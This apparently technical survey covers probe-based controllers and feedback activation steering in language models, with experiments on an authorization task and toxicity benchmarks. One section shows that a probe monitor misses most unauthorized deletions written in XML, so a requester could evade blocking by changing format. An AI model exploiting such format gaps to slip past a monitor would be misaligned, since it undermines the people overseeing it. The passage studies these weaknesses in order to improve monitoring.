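| Option | Wrong answers avoided | Correct answers lost | Net gain if each loss costs 0.2 | If it costs 1 | If it costs 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steer every question | 80 | 63 | 67 | 17 | −109 |
| Entropy switch | 72 | 29 | 66 | 43 | −15 |
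| Probe switch | 52 | 21 | 48 | 31 | −11 |
| No-op | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Steering everything is best by a small margin when correct answers matter little. The entropy switch is best when correct and wrong answers matter equally, and leaving the model alone is best when correct answers matter three times as much as wrong ones. Which option is best would also depend on the mix of questions. Without steering, the three models already answered "I don't know" to 57% to 78% of the questions, which is unlikely to be typical of ordinary use.

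### Weighting a score by the harm

Erramilli tested a limited budget on an authorization task, in which the controller blocks requests or sends them for review instead of steering the model. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct receives a request such as deleting a file. The requests come in pairs for the same operation on the same resource, but only one prompt in each pair grants access. An unauthorized deletion counts as a worse error than an unauthorized read.

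The controller blocks the 10% of requests with the highest scores, sends the next 10% for review and allows the rest. Half the requests are unauthorized, so the controller would allow most violations even with a perfect ranking. With a good ranking, the violations it allows are the least harmful ones.

| Score used to rank the requests | Average loss |
|---|---|
| None, every request allowed | 5.010 |
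| Probe for violations | 3.334 |
| Requested action only, without the permission | 3.176 |
| Probe trained on the cost of the violation | 2.520 |
| Probe for violations × severity | 2.155 |
| Text classifier × severity | 2.032 |
| Model's output score × severity | 1.744 |
| True violations × severity | 1.740 |

The probe for violations had an AUROC of 1.000, but its loss was higher than that of a score that ignored permissions, because the probe used much of the budget on violations that added little to the loss.

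Multiplying the probe's score by the severity of the operation lowered the loss to 2.155 but also lowered the AUROC to 0.954. Suppose the probe gives an authorized deletion a 10% chance of being a violation and an unauthorized read a 90% chance. With severities of 10 and 1, the weighted scores are 1.0 and 0.9, so the authorized deletion now ranks higher. This ranking lowers the AUROC, but it does no harm if both scores are too low to trigger an intervention. In the experiment, the weighted probe didn't block or escalate any authorized requests.

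The improvement was in the average loss. On a measure of the worst losses, the weighted probe scored 14.03 and the requested action alone scored 13.99, a difference well within the uncertainty.

Training on the loss had led to better choices of ablation mask, but here the probe trained on the cost did worse than the weighted probe. A likely reason is that the cost is the product of whether the request is a violation and how severe the operation is, and a linear probe can only add its inputs. For the weighted probe, the experimenter already knew the severity and could multiply by it.

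The last comparison undermines the case for using a probe at all. The prompt asked the model whether to allow the request, and Erramilli took the difference between its scores for the two possible answers. Weighted by severity, this output score had almost the same loss as perfect knowledge of the violations. This is unsurprising because the unedited model had answered the authorization question correctly every time. Erramilli added the output score and the classifier trained on the input text after seeing the main results, so they are not independent confirmation. They are still the right controls, and an experimenter should try both before concluding that an internal probe adds anything. In separate tests on monitoring code, Erramilli also found that AUROC and the number of attacks missed under a fixed budget could rank monitors differently.

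### When the scale of the scores shifts between groups

A probe can separate good cases from bad ones in every group and still treat the groups unequally. Here are invented scores for requests written in two formats:

| Format | Authorized requests | Unauthorized requests |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 1, 2 | 8, 9 |
| XML | −1, 0 | 3, 4 |

The AUROC is 1 within each format and 1 overall. But a controller that can block only two requests will block the two in plain text, so anyone who noticed this could avoid being blocked by writing in XML.

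The authorization task gave a similar result. The test included deletions, which were absent from the training data, in both familiar formats and a new XML format. The probe assigned 63.2% of all interventions to deletions in familiar formats and 18.4% to deletions in XML. These covered all 96 unauthorized deletions in familiar formats, but only 28 of the 96 in XML. The model's output score identified 67 of the 96 in XML. In the XML group, the probe's loss was 5.007, compared with 3.059 for ranking by the requested action alone.

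Setting a separate threshold for each format might solve the problem, as might rescaling the scores within each format. Both require labelled examples from every group the system will handle. Erramilli couldn't test either because the calibration data contained no deletions or XML. Evaluators should therefore report how many harmful cases the switch catches in each group, along with the overall loss.

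### Letting the current error set the strength

A fixed steering strength gives a cheerful text the same push as a hostile one. A feedback loop instead measures how far the model is from a target and pushes in proportion to the gap:

1. Estimate the property from the current activations.
2. Subtract the estimate from the target. The result is the reported error, ê.
3. Add the steering vector d, multiplied by ê and by a constant G, called the gain.
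4. Measure again and repeat.

At each step, h becomes h + Gêd. The push is strong when the error is large and fades as the estimate approaches the target.

The estimate can reach the target when the true property has not. Erramilli derives the exact remaining error for the case where both are linear functions of the activations. The expected response r is how much the estimate rises when d is added once, and the actual response q is how much the true property rises.

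Each step raises the estimate by Grê, so it multiplies the reported error by

p = 1 − Gr

After T steps, the reported error has fallen from ê₀ to pᵀê₀. The estimate has therefore risen by (1 − pᵀ)ê₀. Since adding d once raises the estimate by r, the total amount of d added must be

A = (1 − pᵀ)ê₀ ÷ r

Meanwhile the true property has risen by qA. Let m be the starting mismatch, which is the true value minus the estimate before any edit. The true error was ê₀ − m at the start, so it is now ê₀ − m − qA. Writing the response mismatch as ρ = (q − r) ÷ r gives

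true error = pᵀê₀ − m − ρ(1 − pᵀ)ê₀

The first term is the reported error that remains, the second comes from the starting mismatch and the third from the response mismatch.

Take a gain of 0.35, an expected response of 0.85 and an initial reported error of 1. Then p = 1 − 0.35 × 0.85 = 0.7025. The reported error is 0.70 after one step, 0.17 after five and 0.005 after fifteen. With a starting mismatch of 0.2, the true errors after fifteen steps are as follows:

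| Actual response | Remaining reported error | Starting mismatch term | Response mismatch term | True error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85, as expected | 0.005 | −0.200 | 0 | −0.195 |
| 1.02, 20% higher | 0.005 | −0.200 | −0.199 | −0.394 |
| 0.68, 20% lower | 0.005 | −0.200 | 0.199 | 0.004 |

The reported error is close to zero in all three rows. However, the true value overshoots the target by 0.195 in the first row and by about twice that in the second. Two mistakes happen to cancel in the third. Running the loop longer would not help, because more steps reduce only the reported error.

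The gain affects whether the loop settles. The reported error shrinks only if the gain times the response, Gr, is between 0 and 2, so with an expected response of 0.85 the gain has to be below about 2.35. Above that, each correction overshoots by more than the last.

### Errors outside the reach of the edit

The estimate doesn't have to be right for every possible activation. Suppose the true property is h₁ + 2h₃, the estimate is h₁ alone, and the edit can change only h₁. The estimate leaves out h₃, but the loop never changes h₃, so the error stays constant. If h₃ is 0.1, the estimate is 0.2 too low throughout, and adding 0.2 to it would remove the error for this prompt.

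A wrong weight on h₁, by contrast, causes an error that grows with the total size of the push. If the estimate were 0.8h₁, for example, each edit would move the true property by 25% more than the loop expects. More generally, Erramilli proves that a linear estimate stays correct throughout the loop exactly when it is correct at the start and its weights are correct along every direction in which the edits can push.

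A probe's accuracy on ordinary text doesn't directly test either condition. An experimenter can check the weights by making small edits in both directions and comparing the change in the estimate with the change in the property. In a language model, each new token also changes the activations, so h₃ may stay constant during one step of generation but differ at the next. An offset that was right for the first token can therefore be wrong for later ones.

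### A test on small transformers

To find out whether the formula is useful in a model that isn't linear, Erramilli trained transformers with two blocks on sequences containing two features, x₁ and x₂, each either present or absent. The models learned to predict

y = 0.35x₁ + 0.25x₂ + γx₁x₂

plus some noise. Twelve models learned a target with γ = 1.15, where having both features adds a large bonus, and another twelve learned a target with γ = 0. The loop edited the residual stream after the first block, and the rest of the model then ran as usual.

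Across many combinations of starting mismatch and response mismatch, the formula's predictions had a correlation of 0.952 with the actual final error and the right sign in 96.0% of cases. After a simple rescaling fitted on the other models, its average error was 0.063, compared with 0.302 for predictions based on the starting mismatch alone and 0.367 for those based only on how fast the reported error shrinks. The formula worked as an approximation here, because the later layers were nonlinear enough to change the output by 16% at the largest targets.

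Erramilli then compared an estimator that read the two features separately with one that also had a term for the pair, scoring each by its squared error summed over all 15 steps. When the target included the bonus, the pair term lowered the error from 2.632 to 1.870, or 29.0%, and the error fell in 11 of the 12 models. Without the bonus, the errors were 1.693 and 1.662, and the interval for their difference included zero.

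The 29.0% can't be credited to the estimator alone, because the edit direction changed with it. Combining either estimator with the other's direction made the loop unstable in 10 of the 12 models. The models were also tiny, and the test didn't involve generating text. The experimenter knew the models' two features in advance, but nobody has a list of the relevant features for a large language model.

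### Feedback steering in language models

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (Nguyen, Vu and colleagues, 2025) treats a language model's layers as the steps of a feedback loop. At each layer, the error is the mean difference between activations on desirable and undesirable prompts. Ordinary steering adds a multiple of this difference to the activations, which engineers call proportional control.

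Proportional control leaves an error if something keeps pushing back. In the earlier example, suppose the model undoes 0.03 of the correction at every step. The reported error then settles at 0.03 ÷ 0.2975, or about 0.10, instead of zero. Nguyen and colleagues therefore add two terms that are standard in industrial controllers:

push at layer k = a × (current error) + b × (sum of earlier errors) + c × (change since the last layer)

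The sum keeps growing while an error persists, so it eventually cancels a steady disturbance. The last term reduces the overshoot that the sum can cause. Neither term can correct a starting mismatch or a response mismatch, because the reported error doesn't include them.

In its developers' own tests, this method reduced the share of toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51% in Gemma-2-2B and from 5.80% to 0.72% in Llama-3-8B. The best earlier method, Mean-AcT, reached 0.68% and 1.21%. The differences between the two methods are about as large as the reported variation between runs. The new method also lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 1.8 points in Gemma and 0.8 in Llama.

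However, Nguyen and colleagues compute the errors from averages over training prompts. The resulting vectors are then the same for every new prompt, whatever its activations. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, point out that this is effectively steering without feedback. Their method, A-LQR, measures the activations of the text being generated and adds

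(target − v·h) × Mv

at each layer. Here v is the mean difference scaled to length 1, so the bracket is the reported error. M is a matrix of gains. They compute it in advance from how each layer transforms small changes, in a way that balances missing the target against making large edits.

They also built S-PID, which uses the three-term controller but takes its error from the current activations. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations, with perplexity in brackets. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under another model, Mistral 7B, and a rise can indicate less fluent writing.

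| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 4.16 (8.95) | 5.14 (6.74) | 3.26 (8.30) |
| Mean-AcT | 0.50 (8.70) | 0.72 (7.92) | 3.64 (10.03) |
| Three-term controller, errors computed in advance | 0.86 (8.20) | 0.70 (7.59) | 3.52 (8.99) |
| S-PID, errors measured during use | 0.80 (11.68) | 0.66 (8.10) | 0.60 (8.17) |
| A-LQR | 0.18 (12.26) | 0.12 (8.35) | 0.12 (9.01) |

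In this comparison, the three-term controller of Nguyen and colleagues had no clear advantage over Mean-AcT, and neither method reduced toxicity in Qwen. Measuring the error during use made a large difference in Qwen but very little in the other two models. A-LQR had the lowest toxicity in all three models. It probably did better than S-PID because of how A-LQR turns an error into an edit, since both methods aim at the same targets and read the current activations.

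Perplexity rose by 37% in Gemma, although Skifstad and colleagues describe the increases as minimal. They also tuned every method themselves and did not compare the methods at equal levels of side effects, so part of A-LQR's lead may come from stronger steering.

The side effects were clearer when A-LQR steered models towards truthful answers on TruthfulQA. The score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones. A-LQR raised it from 53 to 76 in Qwen-2.5-14B and from 55 to 85 in Qwen-2.5-32B, but MMLU accuracy fell by about seven points in both. A rival method, ODESteer, reached 72 in the 14B model and lost less than one point on MMLU. Someone who needed the model for general questions might reasonably prefer ODESteer.

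Even with feedback, the user still has to choose a strength by setting the target. Skifstad and colleagues found that the target needed to make a concept appear in stories varied by concept. They also proved a limit on how far v·h can end up from its target, but this limit doesn't cover the gap between v·h and actual toxicity or truthfulness. That gap could be large, since the mean difference was a much weaker detector than the best probe in Sadeghi and Becker's experiments.

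Two additions would make such experiments easier to interpret. First, they could include a control that applies the same vectors at a fixed strength, chosen to give the same average side effect as the feedback method. Any remaining difference would then come from adapting the strength to the text. Second, they could record the behaviour alongside v·h at several targets, which would show whether the behaviour responds to the edits as the estimate predicts.
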